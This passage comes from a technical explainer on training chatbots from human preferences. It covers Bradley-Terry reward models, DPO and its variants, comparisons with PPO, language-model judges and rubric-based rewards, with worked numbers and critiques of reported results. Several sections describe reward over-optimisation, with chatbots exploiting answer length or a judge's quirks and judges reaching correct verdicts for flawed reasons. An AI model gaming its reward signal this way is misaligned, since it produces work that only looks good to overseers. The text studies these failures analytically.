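where the loss is the usual one for imitating an answer, minus the logarithm of its probability. If the model already finds the chosen answer much more likely, training demands a wider gap. Fang and colleagues report a 13% improvement over Bradley-Terry in ranking role-play answers. Their full method also finds extra training pairs in unlabelled data, so the margin may not deserve all the credit. Adding up the loss over every token also makes a long answer look unlikely, so the margin will partly reflect which answer is longer.

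### Training on both

Wang and colleagues trained on ratings first and comparisons afterwards. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* describes a model that learns from both at once. One language model feeds two final layers, one that produces a Bradley-Terry score and one that predicts ratings for several attributes, such as correctness and verbosity. Training minimises the sum of the two layers' losses. The comparisons and ratings can come from different answers.

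Both layers did better than models trained for one task. With the small Gemma model, the Bradley-Terry score on RewardBench rose from 64.2 to 71.0. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the score based on the average of the predicted ratings rose from 66.0 to 79.9. But the joint model was trained on two datasets and each single-task model on only one, so the extra data could account for some of the gain. The same caveat applies to the paper's claim that a 7-billion-parameter model can outperform one with 70 billion. The smaller model scored 89.0 and the larger 88.8, but the smaller one was trained on 40,000 more comparisons.

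The tests for over-optimisation include a fairer control, which averages the scores of two separate models, one trained on each dataset. The researchers retrained a chatbot with PPO on prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, and a larger reward model supplied the gold scores. The separate models did well under PPO, but with best-of-n they did worse than Bradley-Terry alone because the weak rating model lowered the average. The joint model's gold score kept rising in both tests. This supports sharing one language model between the two tasks, to the extent that the gold reward model's scores reflect people's judgments.

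*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) goes the other way and learns a rating scale from comparisons. The model gives every answer a probability for each possible rating instead of a single score. The chance that the chosen answer wins is the chance that its rating is higher:

P(chosen beats rejected) = Σ_s p_chosen(s) × P(rejected rates below s)

Suppose answer A gets a rating of 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and answer B gets them with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. A wins with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.51, B wins with probability 0.16, and they tie with probability 0.33. The model needs no separate rule for ties. If raters disagree sharply about an answer, it can have high probabilities at both ends of the scale, which a single score can't express. Bradley-Terry, which assumes Gumbel errors, is a special case of the continuous version.

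A version with 32 billion parameters averaged 68.5 on three benchmarks, against 64.3 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model. Its lead comes entirely from one benchmark, RMB, where it scored 75.6 against 57.9. The Bradley-Terry model scored higher on PPE-P, which tests agreement with human preferences, by 68.3 to 63.9, and was slightly ahead on the third benchmark. The two models were also built on different language models, so the comparison is weak evidence about the Bradley-Terry formula.

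Comparisons alone don't tie these ratings to any outside standard, so the researchers added labels marking some answers as good, normal or bad and trained the model to rate those answers within the matching part of the scale. This raised the average on the three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points, depending on the model's size, but lowered the RewardBench score by 0.2 to 2.4 points.

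## Can the chatbot be trained on the rankings without a reward model?

Several methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot on people's judgements directly.

### Imitating the winners

The simplest option is supervised fine-tuning on the answers that raters ranked first. If a rater ranks three answers about the seasons in the order A, B, C, the developer adds A to the training examples and the chatbot learns to imitate it. This needs no model of how raters choose, so it doesn't rely on Bradley-Terry. It resembles rejection sampling, except that people pick the best answers from ones that already exist.

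The drawback is that this method ignores B and C. Imitating A makes all of its features more likely, including those it shares with B, such as a confident tone and a mention of the sun. The chatbot gets no signal that B ranked lower because of its false claim about the Earth's orbit. The problem is worse if the data consist of separate pairs, because B wins its comparison with C and so becomes an example to imitate too.

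In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tried this method on summaries of Reddit posts, using the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries did not significantly improve the model. A model trained on the same comparisons with their own method produced summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones about 61% of the time.

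### How DPO removes the reward model

That method, DPO, uses both answers in each pair. It starts from the policy that strikes the best balance between high scores and a low KL penalty, in which an answer's probability is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). Solving this for the score gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and β ln Z(x) is the same in both. Subtracting one score from the other removes it. With y_w for the chosen answer and y_l for the rejected one,

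P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(β ln(π\*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β ln(π\*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

The seasons example confirms this. With β = 1, the best policy raised A's probability from 0.2 to 0.53 and lowered B's from 0.3 to 0.29. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.97 for A and −0.03 for B. They differ by 1, which was the gap between A's and B's Bradley-Terry scores.

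The chatbot can therefore act as its own reward model. Its implicit score for an answer is β times the logarithm of how many times likelier the answer has become since training began. To fit these scores to the comparisons, DPO puts the chatbot being trained, π, in place of π\* and minimises the usual Bradley-Terry loss:

L = −ln σ(β ln(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β ln(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

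Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the chosen answer 1.5 times as likely as it was and the rejected answer half as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.405 and −0.693, so the gap between the implicit scores is 0.1 × 1.099 = 0.11. The predicted probability of the rater's choice is σ(0.11) = 0.527, and the loss is −ln 0.527 = 0.64. Before training, both ratios were 1, the predicted probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69. The chosen answer's probability has tripled relative to the rejected answer's, but the prediction has barely changed, because with a small β the chatbot must change a lot to represent even a mild preference.

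Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step is β times the probability, based on the implicit scores, that the rejected answer would be preferred, here 0.1 × 0.473 = 0.047. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, training could make the chatbot's output degenerate.

DPO is much simpler to run than PPO. The chatbot generates no text during training, and DPO needs only two models, the chatbot and its frozen reference copy. PPO usually needs a reward model and a value network as well.

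DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption. Its loss contains the logistic function of a score gap, and Rafailov and colleagues describe the method as fitting a Bradley-Terry model written in different terms. DPO therefore has the same problems as that model when no set of scores fits the raters' choices. In the earlier 70% cycle, for example, the best-fitting scores are equal if raters compare all three pairs equally often, so DPO's best fit leaves the relative probabilities of the three answers unchanged.

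### What the pairs leave open

The DPO loss depends only on how the odds between the two answers have changed. In the worked example, the odds of the chosen answer tripled. They would also have tripled if the chosen answer had become 0.9 times as likely as before and the rejected one 0.3 times as likely. The loss would be the same, although the chatbot would be less likely to write either answer. The probability they lose goes to other answers, which may be ones no rater has seen.

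Suppose raters compare only A and B, and A wins by 73 votes to 27. At β = 1, a policy fits these votes perfectly if it makes A 1.8 times as likely as B. The policy from the earlier section does this, with 53% for A, 29% for B and 18% for C, but so does a policy that answers C 90% of the time, A 6.4% and B 3.6%.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker example. The reference model gives each of two answers half the time and never gives a third. In the only comparison in the data, the first answer beats the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer has zero probability, so a policy can minimize it while giving the third answer 90% of the time. PPO can't produce this policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for any policy that gives an answer the reference model never gives.

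Real language models give every answer some probability, so this exact case can't arise, but Xu and colleagues found a milder version when they trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible answers each. The reward model gave high scores to some answers missing from the comparisons. DPO also made some uncompared answers more likely, raising one from 11% to 23%. PPO used the faulty reward model but kept these answers rare, because its KL penalty applies to every answer the policy produces, including those nobody has compared.

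### When one answer always wins

A second weakness shows up when one answer wins every recorded comparison. The Bradley-Terry model predicts a 100% chance of winning only if the score gap is infinite. In DPO, the gap is β times the change in the log odds, so that change must also be infinite for any value of β, and the chatbot should never write the losing answer. β is supposed to set the strength of the KL penalty, but here it has no effect on the final policy.

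Unanimous agreement among a few raters is weak evidence for anything so extreme. If 80% of all raters would prefer A to B, three raters will all prefer A about half the time. Most pairs in preference datasets have only one label, so most are automatically unanimous.

Developers train a separate reward model with the same loss as DPO, but usually for a single pass, and the gaps between its scores stay finite. The KL penalty then applies in full when they use those scores to retrain the chatbot. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that removing the reward model also removes this source of restraint, so a chatbot trained with DPO can end up giving the same answer to a prompt every time.

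Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a remedy. Instead of a score that can grow without limit, the chatbot tries to maximise its chance of winning a comparison:

average probability of beating a comparison answer − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here τ does the job of β. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has some force. The aim leads to a squared loss that, like DPO's, needs only the stored pairs:

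L = (h − 1/(2τ))²

where h is the change in the log odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one. In the worked example h is ln 3, or 1.10. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so the loss is 15.2. If h overshoots to 7, training brings it back down, whereas DPO would keep pushing it up.

When raters disagree about a pair, each vote for the winner pulls h towards 1/(2τ) and each vote for the loser pulls it towards −1/(2τ). If a share p of raters prefers the winner, h settles at the average of these two values, weighted by votes, which is (p − ½)/τ. For a single pair, with β and τ both at 0.1, the two methods multiply the odds of the winner by very different amounts.

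| Votes for the winner | DPO multiplies its odds by | IPO multiplies its odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 | 2.7 |
| 73% | 21,000 | 10 |
| 90% | 3.5 billion | 55 |
| 100% | no limit | 148 |

The important feature of the IPO column is its ceiling. The difference in overall level means little, because a developer would choose β and τ separately.

IPO doesn't rely on Bradley-Terry, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, calls it free of any preference model. But it still reduces each answer to one number, its average win rate, which *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) defines as the expected chance of beating an answer from the reference model. This win rate is close to the Borda count. In the earlier example, where 55% of raters put A first but B scored higher, IPO would also favour B if the comparison answers were spread evenly.

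IPO's fixed target has drawbacks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that the target gap is the same for every pair, which is too large when two answers are nearly equal and too small when one is far better. Votes on both sides would correct this, but a pair labeled only once has a vote on just one side. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO can reach zero loss on a pair while the chatbot still gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. At τ = 0.1, this happens if the rejected answer was more than 148 times as likely as the chosen one before training. Such ratios are common between whole answers. If each token has a probability of one half, eight extra tokens divide an answer's probability by 256.

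The survey reports evidence that IPO avoids DPO's overfitting, but that evidence comes from a small synthetic experiment rather than from training chatbots. The 2024 study of scaling laws for direct methods found that over-optimisation also affects these methods in general.

### Learning from good and bad labels

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains the chatbot on single answers that someone has marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. For example, it can use a thumbs up for B from a user who never saw A. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains.

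*Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the loss in outline as

L = w × (1 − h)

where w is a weight, which can differ between good and bad answers. If s is the answer's implicit score, as in DPO, and z is the reference point, then h is σ(s − z) for a good answer and σ(z − s) for a bad one. The reference point is roughly the average implicit score of the chatbot's current answers. Training therefore tries to push good answers above that average and bad ones below it.

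KTO also differs from DPO in how much it adjusts the chatbot on examples that the chatbot scores very wrongly. If a good answer scores 5 below the reference point, the slope of the logistic function is 0.007, so KTO makes almost no adjustment. If the chosen answer in DPO scores 5 below the rejected one, the adjustment is at 99% of its full strength. Mislabelled examples should therefore do less harm in KTO, but it may also learn too little from correct examples that are hard to learn.

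KTO doesn't use the Bradley-Terry model, since it never predicts the result of a comparison. It still uses the logistic curve, but as an assumption about how people value an answer. If a developer makes the labels by splitting each pair into a good answer and a bad one, KTO has the same problem as the pointwise classifier, because a good answer that lost to a better one is labeled bad.

### Dropping the reference model too

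DPO, IPO and KTO all need the frozen reference model. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) does without it and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. For answers of |y_w| and |y_l| tokens, the loss is

L = −ln σ((β / |y_w|) ln π(y_w | x) − (β / |y_l|) ln π(y_l | x) − γ)

where γ is a margin by which the chosen answer should win. Suppose the chosen answer has 40 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and the rejected one has 60 tokens with an average of −0.8. Adding up the tokens gives −40 and −48, so the chosen answer looks more likely, but only because it is shorter. Per token, the rejected answer is ahead by 0.2. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the number inside σ is −0.9 and the loss is 1.24, so training makes a substantial correction.

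Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show where this loss comes from. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the chatbot's answers are. Repeating the DPO derivation then gives a score of β ln π(y | x), with no reference model, and Z(x) cancels as before. The division by length and the margin are practical additions that don't follow from the derivation. Dividing by length is meant to keep the chatbot from exploiting the length of its answers.

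SimPO still uses Bradley-Terry but adds a margin. The margin is there for training and doesn't describe how raters choose. With a margin of γ = 0.5 and two equal scores, the formula gives each answer a 38% chance of winning, so the two chances add up to 76% instead of 100%.

An entropy bonus is a weak substitute for a reference model once the chatbot starts writing its own training answers. Çağatan and Akgün used reinforcement learning with such a bonus to train summarisation models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The middle model over-optimised at every setting they report and never beat its starting point. The smallest improved at a low learning rate, but it did about as well without the bonus. Training with a KL penalty stayed stable at a learning rate ten times higher. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO avoids these problems because its fixed dataset and margin constrain the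 chatbot. They ran each setting only once, so the odd result for the middle model may be chance.

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) drops the reference model and the separate stage of supervised fine-tuning. Raheja and Pochhi write its loss as the usual imitation loss on the chosen answer plus λ times a term that compares the two answers' odds. If P is an answer's typical probability per token, its odds are P/(1 − P), and the second term is

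−ln(odds(y_w) / (odds(y_w) + odds(y_l)))

With P = 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, the fraction is 0.6 and the term is 0.51. ORPO trains the chatbot to imitate the chosen answers and adds this term to account for the rejected ones, which imitation alone ignores.

ORPO uses the Bradley-Terry formula in its original form, dividing one answer's strength by the sum of both answers' strengths, with each answer's odds as its strength. It therefore compares scores the same way DPO does, although the scores themselves differ. Raheja and Pochhi nonetheless list the odds ratio as a preference model separate from Bradley-Terry.

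### Does DPO match reinforcement learning?

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO did at least as well as PPO. On the Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO had a win rate of 61% and PPO had 57%. Human raters who compared the two directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. When the models summarized news articles without further training, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's did so 26% of the time. The models had at most 6 billion parameters.

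The PPO baseline may have been weak, which is a reason for caution. For the dialogue test, Rafailov and colleagues used a chatbot that others had trained with PPO, but couldn't find a prompt or sampling setting at which it beat Pythia 2.8B, a base model with no preference training. Xu and colleagues later showed how much PPO depends on its settings. On introductory programming problems, a basic version of PPO cut a chatbot's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised the rate to 44.4%.

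With these improvements, PPO beat DPO on dialogue. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied. They also tested an iterative version of DPO, in which the chatbot writes new answers and a reward model labels them. PPO's lead over this version was smaller, at 36% to 28%.

The gap was larger on a safety dataset, where another model judged 99.5% of PPO's answers safe but only 55.4% of DPO's. Much of the difference arose because the answers in the dataset differed from the chatbot's own. When Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned the chatbot on safe answers from the dataset, DPO's share of safe answers rose to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe brought it to 95.8%. Four rounds of the iterative version of DPO raised it to 99.9%, although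 PPO's answers were still more helpful.

The most lopsided results involve code. On competition problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% before this training, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after ordinary DPO, which left it writing meaningless fragments. These results are weak evidence about reward models, because PPO's reward came from running test cases instead. PPO also did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 7-billion-parameter model on another set of coding problems.

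Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a broader comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained Tülu 2 13B with each method on five preference datasets, ranging from Reddit-style web votes to answers judged by language models. PPO's reward model learned from the same pairs as DPO. PPO had the higher average across 11 benchmarks in six categories for every dataset, but its average lead was only 0.7 points.

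| Category | PPO's lead over DPO (points) |
|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Following instructions | +0.1 |

PPO's safety lead comes almost entirely from one dataset, votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. Both methods made the chatbot less safe when trained on those votes, but DPO reduced safety more. On the other four datasets, PPO was 0.2 points behind DPO on safety on average. PPO's coding lead is more consistent, since it scored higher than DPO on all five datasets.

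The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of method. With DPO alone, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets, against 56.8 before this training. A developer with a fixed budget would probably gain more from better comparisons than from switching to PPO. On a newer 8-billion-parameter chatbot, PPO averaged 64.9 with a small reward model and 65.8 with a large one, compared with 64.1 for DPO. The paper's text says that DPO did better here, but its reported scores are higher for PPO. With a different mix of prompts, PPO's average fell to 58.9, so the more complicated method can also fail in more ways.

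The gap can also nearly close, as it did in the RewardBench 2 experiments.

### Why fresh answers might help

PPO and DPO differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't show which difference causes a gap in performance. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) removed most of these differences by using the DPO loss for both offline and online training. The offline version trained on stored human comparisons of Reddit summaries. For the online version, they first fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned model. The chatbot then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the chatbot was trained with DPO on the best and the worst.

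Both versions took the same number of training steps with the same settings. With GPT-4o as judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant when the researchers used less human data. A round of online training with no new human labels also improved a chatbot already trained with offline DPO.

This is puzzling, because training a reward model on the comparisons can lose information but can't add any. Swamy and colleagues prove that training with a reward model and training directly on the comparisons produce the same policy if the reward model and the chatbot can represent exactly the same set of scores and training finds the best fit.

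One proposed explanation is that feedback on fresh answers is more useful than feedback on old ones. As the chatbot changes, it writes things that the stored pairs don't cover, and DPO can't correct them. Raheja and Pochhi describe a theorem that, to be sure of reaching the best policy, offline methods need data covering the answers of every policy the chatbot might become, whereas online methods need to cover only the best policy's answers. Xu and colleagues' improvement from iterative DPO also fits this explanation.

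Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it. Earlier researchers had added an explicit KL penalty to DPO, measured on fresh answers, but this didn't close the gap completely. Swamy and colleagues also nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training, which should have helped if fresh answers were valuable in themselves, but the win rate hardly changed.

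They favour a different explanation, that scoring an answer is easier to learn than writing one. A reward model reads the finished seasons answer, so it can reject B just by recognising the claim that summer brings the Earth closest to the sun. The chatbot has to choose each token before the later ones exist, so after "The Earth" it must already favour "'s axis leans" over "follows an oval path". DPO learns all these choices directly from the comparisons, while the online route first learns the simpler scoring rule and then searches only among chatbots that score well on it.

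On comparisons held out from training, ordinary reward models were more accurate than the implicit scores of a DPO-trained chatbot, though both had learned from the same data. A reward model much smaller than the chatbot picked the best of several summaries about as well as a full-sized one, which suggests that the scoring rule is fairly simple.

If the explanation is right, the gap should also vanish when writing is no harder than scoring. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. When the task was to write a two-word summary, online training added only about one point. When summaries were scored by their word overlap with a particular human-written summary, it added nothing. Scoring by overlap requires knowing the human-written summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it.

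Both test results have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave any method little room for improvement. And a reward model that isn't given the human-written summary will predict the overlap badly, so its labels would be poor training data whichever explanation is right. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their hypothesis than against its rivals. All their experiments used summaries and relatively small models.

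On either account, DPO gains most when developers add back the reward model it was designed to avoid. The online and iterative versions, which closed much of the gap on dialogue and safety, both need one to label the new answers, unless people or some other judge can do it.

### What developers use

DPO's low cost made it popular for open models. Ivison and colleagues list Tülu 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct as strong chatbots trained with it. The largest developers seem to have been slower to give up reward models. Swamy and colleagues wrote in 2025 that training the most capable models almost always involved a reward model followed by online reinforcement learning, but the reports they cited were from 2023 and 2024. Amazon's 2026 Rufus-Air recipe also uses this method in its RLHF stage. One recipe can't show what is typical, but it shows that cheaper direct methods haven't completely replaced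 the older approach.

Some newer work keeps DPO's mathematics but brings back the reward model. *GIFT* (Wang, 2025) has the chatbot write 16 answers to each prompt and scores each answer twice, once with a reward model and once with DPO's implicit score. It rescales both sets of scores to the same average and spread, then trains the chatbot to reduce the squared difference between them. The rescaling cancels Z(x) without needing pairs and removes β from the loss.

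On AlpacaEval, with a correction for length, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter chatbot's win rate to 48.8%, compared with 35.3% for GRPO with the same reward model. At 32 billion parameters, the win rates were 61.4% and 53.1%. But the 7-billion-parameter chatbot's answers were almost twice as long as those of the chatbot trained with GRPO, and the correction may not fully remove the effect of such a large difference. On Arena-Hard, with a correction for style, the 7-billion-parameter chatbot scored 3.0, compared with 3.2 for GRPO.

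## Can a language model judge or a written rubric replace the fitted score?

PPO, GRPO and the online versions of DPO all need something to judge the chatbot's new answers. So far that has usually been a model fitted to human comparisons. A developer can instead use a general-purpose language model as the judge, score each answer against written criteria, or run a program that checks whether the answer is right.

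### Asking a language model

A language model can judge answers without further training. Software gives it the prompt and two answers, asks which is better, and reads the choice from the end of its reply. The software can also give it one answer and ask for a score. The developer no longer needs raters, a preference dataset or the Bradley-Terry formula, and can change the standard by rewriting the instructions. But the chatbot then learns to produce whatever answers the judge rates highly.

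Whether a language model judge beats a fitted score depends heavily on the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, tested both on seven sets of questions about which answer is better. GPT-5, with no special training as a judge, averaged 74.6%, while the best conventional reward model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 71.8%. GPT-4o averaged 65.3%, less than a conventional reward model with 8 billion parameters (68.7%).

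### Writing a critique first

A generative reward model is a language model trained to judge answers. It writes a critique and then gives a score or picks a winner. For answer B, the fluent but false explanation of the seasons, it might write that the Earth is closest to the sun in January and then give a low score. A conventional reward model has to do any such checking in a single pass through the network, without writing out its reasoning.

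Training still uses human comparisons, but reinforcement learning replaces the Bradley-Terry loss. The model writes several critiques and verdicts for each labelled pair, and training makes those that agree with the raters more likely.

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia trained both kinds of reward model on the same dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, so the comparison is unusually direct. They tested the models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. In RM-Bench, many of the wrong answers are right answers with a small error inserted. JudgeBench tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. Each cell gives the RM-Bench score, then the JudgeBench score.

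| Human comparisons used | Bradley-Terry | Generative | Generative, average of 32 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, English | 79.9, 73.7 | 82.8, 73.4 | 84.1, 77.1 |
| HelpSteer3, other languages | 82.4, 69.4 | 84.2, 72.3 | 85.5, 76.3 |
| HelpSteer3, all | 78.5, 68.9 | 82.7, 75.1 | 84.0, 78.6 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3, 68.6 | 81.7, 72.0 | 83.4, 75.7 |

The best generative scores, 84.2 and 75.1, are only slightly above the best Bradley-Terry scores, 82.4 and 73.7. With the same data, the generative model led by 2 to 4 points on RM-Bench, and on JudgeBench the difference ranged from almost nothing to 6 points.

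The two columns also differ in the underlying language model. The Bradley-Terry models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. The researchers tried and failed to build the generative model on it too, and concluded that the method needs a model that reasons before it responds. They switched to a related 49-billion-parameter model trained to do so, but didn't train a Bradley-Terry model from it, so part of the generative model's lead may come from the better starting model.

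The breakdown by subject supports this suspicion. For the models trained on other languages, the generative version scored higher than the Bradley-Terry model on maths (91.9 against 82.4) and code (74.7 against 66.8), where a model that reasons well can work out the answer itself. It scored lower on chat (77.2 against 86.2), and was also about eight points behind on chat with the HelpSteer2-Preference data. So the critique helped least on open-ended questions, where developers most need a learned reward.

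Writing a critique of each answer also takes far more computation than scoring it with a conventional reward model, which needs about as much as generating one token. A critique may run to hundreds of tokens. Wang and colleagues put the difference at more than 100 times per answer, so averaging the scores from 32 critiques takes over 3,000 times as much computation. At 300 tokens per critique, judging the 256,000 answers in an InstructGPT run would mean writing about 77 million tokens. Wang and colleagues consider critiques much less practical for RLHF, and used only Bradley-Terry models to retrain a chatbot.

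That retraining is another reason to be cautious about a lead of a few points. The Bradley-Terry model trained on English comparisons raised the chatbot's Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 87.0. The one trained on other languages raised it only to 69.8, even though it had the higher RM-Bench score.

### The right choice for the wrong reason

If a generative reward model picks A over B because A "has a friendlier tone", its verdict matches the label and it earns full reward, even though it missed the mistake about the Earth's orbit. A coin flip would earn the reward half the time. In maths, by contrast, there are so many possible answers that bad reasoning rarely leads to the right one.

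Wang and colleagues at Alibaba measured how often this happens. They took comparisons from HelpSteer3, whose raters had explained their choices in writing, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro check whether each judge's critique matched the rater's main points. When the judges chose correctly, their critiques were still flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter generative reward model.

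Their remedy is to pay extra for good reasons. A verdict that contradicts the label earns 0, and one that matches it earns 1, plus a bonus if the critique resembles the rater's. They measure resemblance with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's points that the rater also made) and recall (the share of the rater's points that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

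The bonus requires an F1 above 0.5. If the rater made two main points, a critique containing only one matching point has precision 1 and recall 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67 and it earns the bonus. Adding two irrelevant complaints lowers precision to one third and F1 to 0.4, so the critique no longer earns the bonus. This discourages the model from listing every conceivable fault.

The human's written critique contains information that a language model doesn't reliably supply by itself. On 49 critiques that the researchers had checked, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged soundness correctly 73% of the time unaided and 92% when it could compare them with the human's critique. For the smaller GPT-5 mini, which the researchers used in training, the figures were 49% and 86%. The sample is tiny, but the differences are large. A critique that finds a real fault the rater overlooked would still score poorly, and raters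 may not know or admit what influenced them.

Few datasets include written critiques, so the researchers trained a regression model to predict the reward, including the bonus, for pairs without one. They had to keep retraining it as the judge's critiques changed, because a fixed version became steadily less accurate. The method therefore still uses a fitted score, but to evaluate the judge rather than the chatbot's answers.

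Rewarding the judge for good reasons helped a little. The 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 61.6% on the seven tests without this bonus. The paper reports an average of 64.8% with the bonus, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%. A 32-billion-parameter judge reached 73.0%, slightly above the 70-billion-parameter conventional model, but the smaller judge remained behind conventional models of similar size.

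### Marking against a rubric

A rubric breaks the question "is this a good answer?" into smaller ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, had GPT-4.1 write a list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, each with a weight from 1 to 3. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1 mini, then decided which criteria an answer met. The score is the weighted share:

r = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and vᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. An invented rubric for the seasons question shows how the marks add up.

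| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes the seasons to the tilt of the Earth's axis | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Doesn't claim that the Earth is closer to the sun in summer | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains that the tilt makes sunlight steeper or days longer | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions that the southern half has the opposite seasons | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 0.89 | 0 | 0.67 |

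The rubric ranks C, which is terse but true, above B, unlike the rater in the original example. It can do this because whoever wrote it knew why seasons happen. Zhang and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to put the facts into the criteria so that the grader doesn't have to know them. For example, a criterion should say "mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" rather than "mentions the capital". But if the rubric's writer believed that summer happens because the Earth is nearer the sun, every answer would be graded against that mistake.

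Rubrics don't need comparisons or a theory of how raters choose, but they replace Bradley-Terry's assumptions with two others: that someone can list what matters, and that the items trade off at fixed rates. Under a weighted sum, an answer can make up for a dangerous error by meeting enough minor criteria. Zhang and colleagues accept that a weighted average isn't the best way to combine the marks.

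They were more concerned about ties. Two very good answers often meet the same criteria, and in training with a KL penalty, mistakes about the best answers matter far more than mistakes about poor ones. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, the best policy draws 63% of its answers from the top-scoring tenth and less than 1% from the bottom half.

Their solution is to show GPT-4.1 the two highest-scoring answers from a pool, have it add or revise criteria to separate them, and repeat. In one medical example, two answers correctly diagnosed a blood clot behind the eye and each scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 then added criteria, including a requirement for urgent imaging that only one answer met, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

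To compare the rubrics with a Bradley-Terry reward model, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on health questions using GRPO. The win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model won against Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained version of the same base model. HealthBench is a separate test that scores answers against rubrics written by medical experts.

| Source of the reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
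|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, pairs of the chatbot's own answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Bradley-Terry, pairs of Gemini 2.5 Pro answers | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Bradley-Terry, both kinds of pair | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric refined on one pair by a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Rubric refined on one pair by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric refined on four pairs by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 0.335 |
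| Rubric refined on four pairs from 16 strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

A rubric written from the prompt alone did worse than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the chatbot's own answers. Only the rubrics refined on four pairs beat the best Bradley-Terry result, and the best of them led by 3.7 points. With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so this lead is only suggestive. The lead on HealthBench is more convincing, although answers there are also graded by rubric, which may favour a chatbot trained on rubrics.

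The Bradley-Terry baseline was also weaker than it could have been. It was trained for ten passes over 5,000 to 10,000 pairs instead of the usual one. It was built on a Llama model but used to train a Qwen chatbot, and a similar mismatch hurt PPO in the RewardBench 2 experiments. The best rubrics, meanwhile, drew on answers from 16 of the strongest models available. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Bradley-Terry models can learn from other models' answers when they have far more of them.

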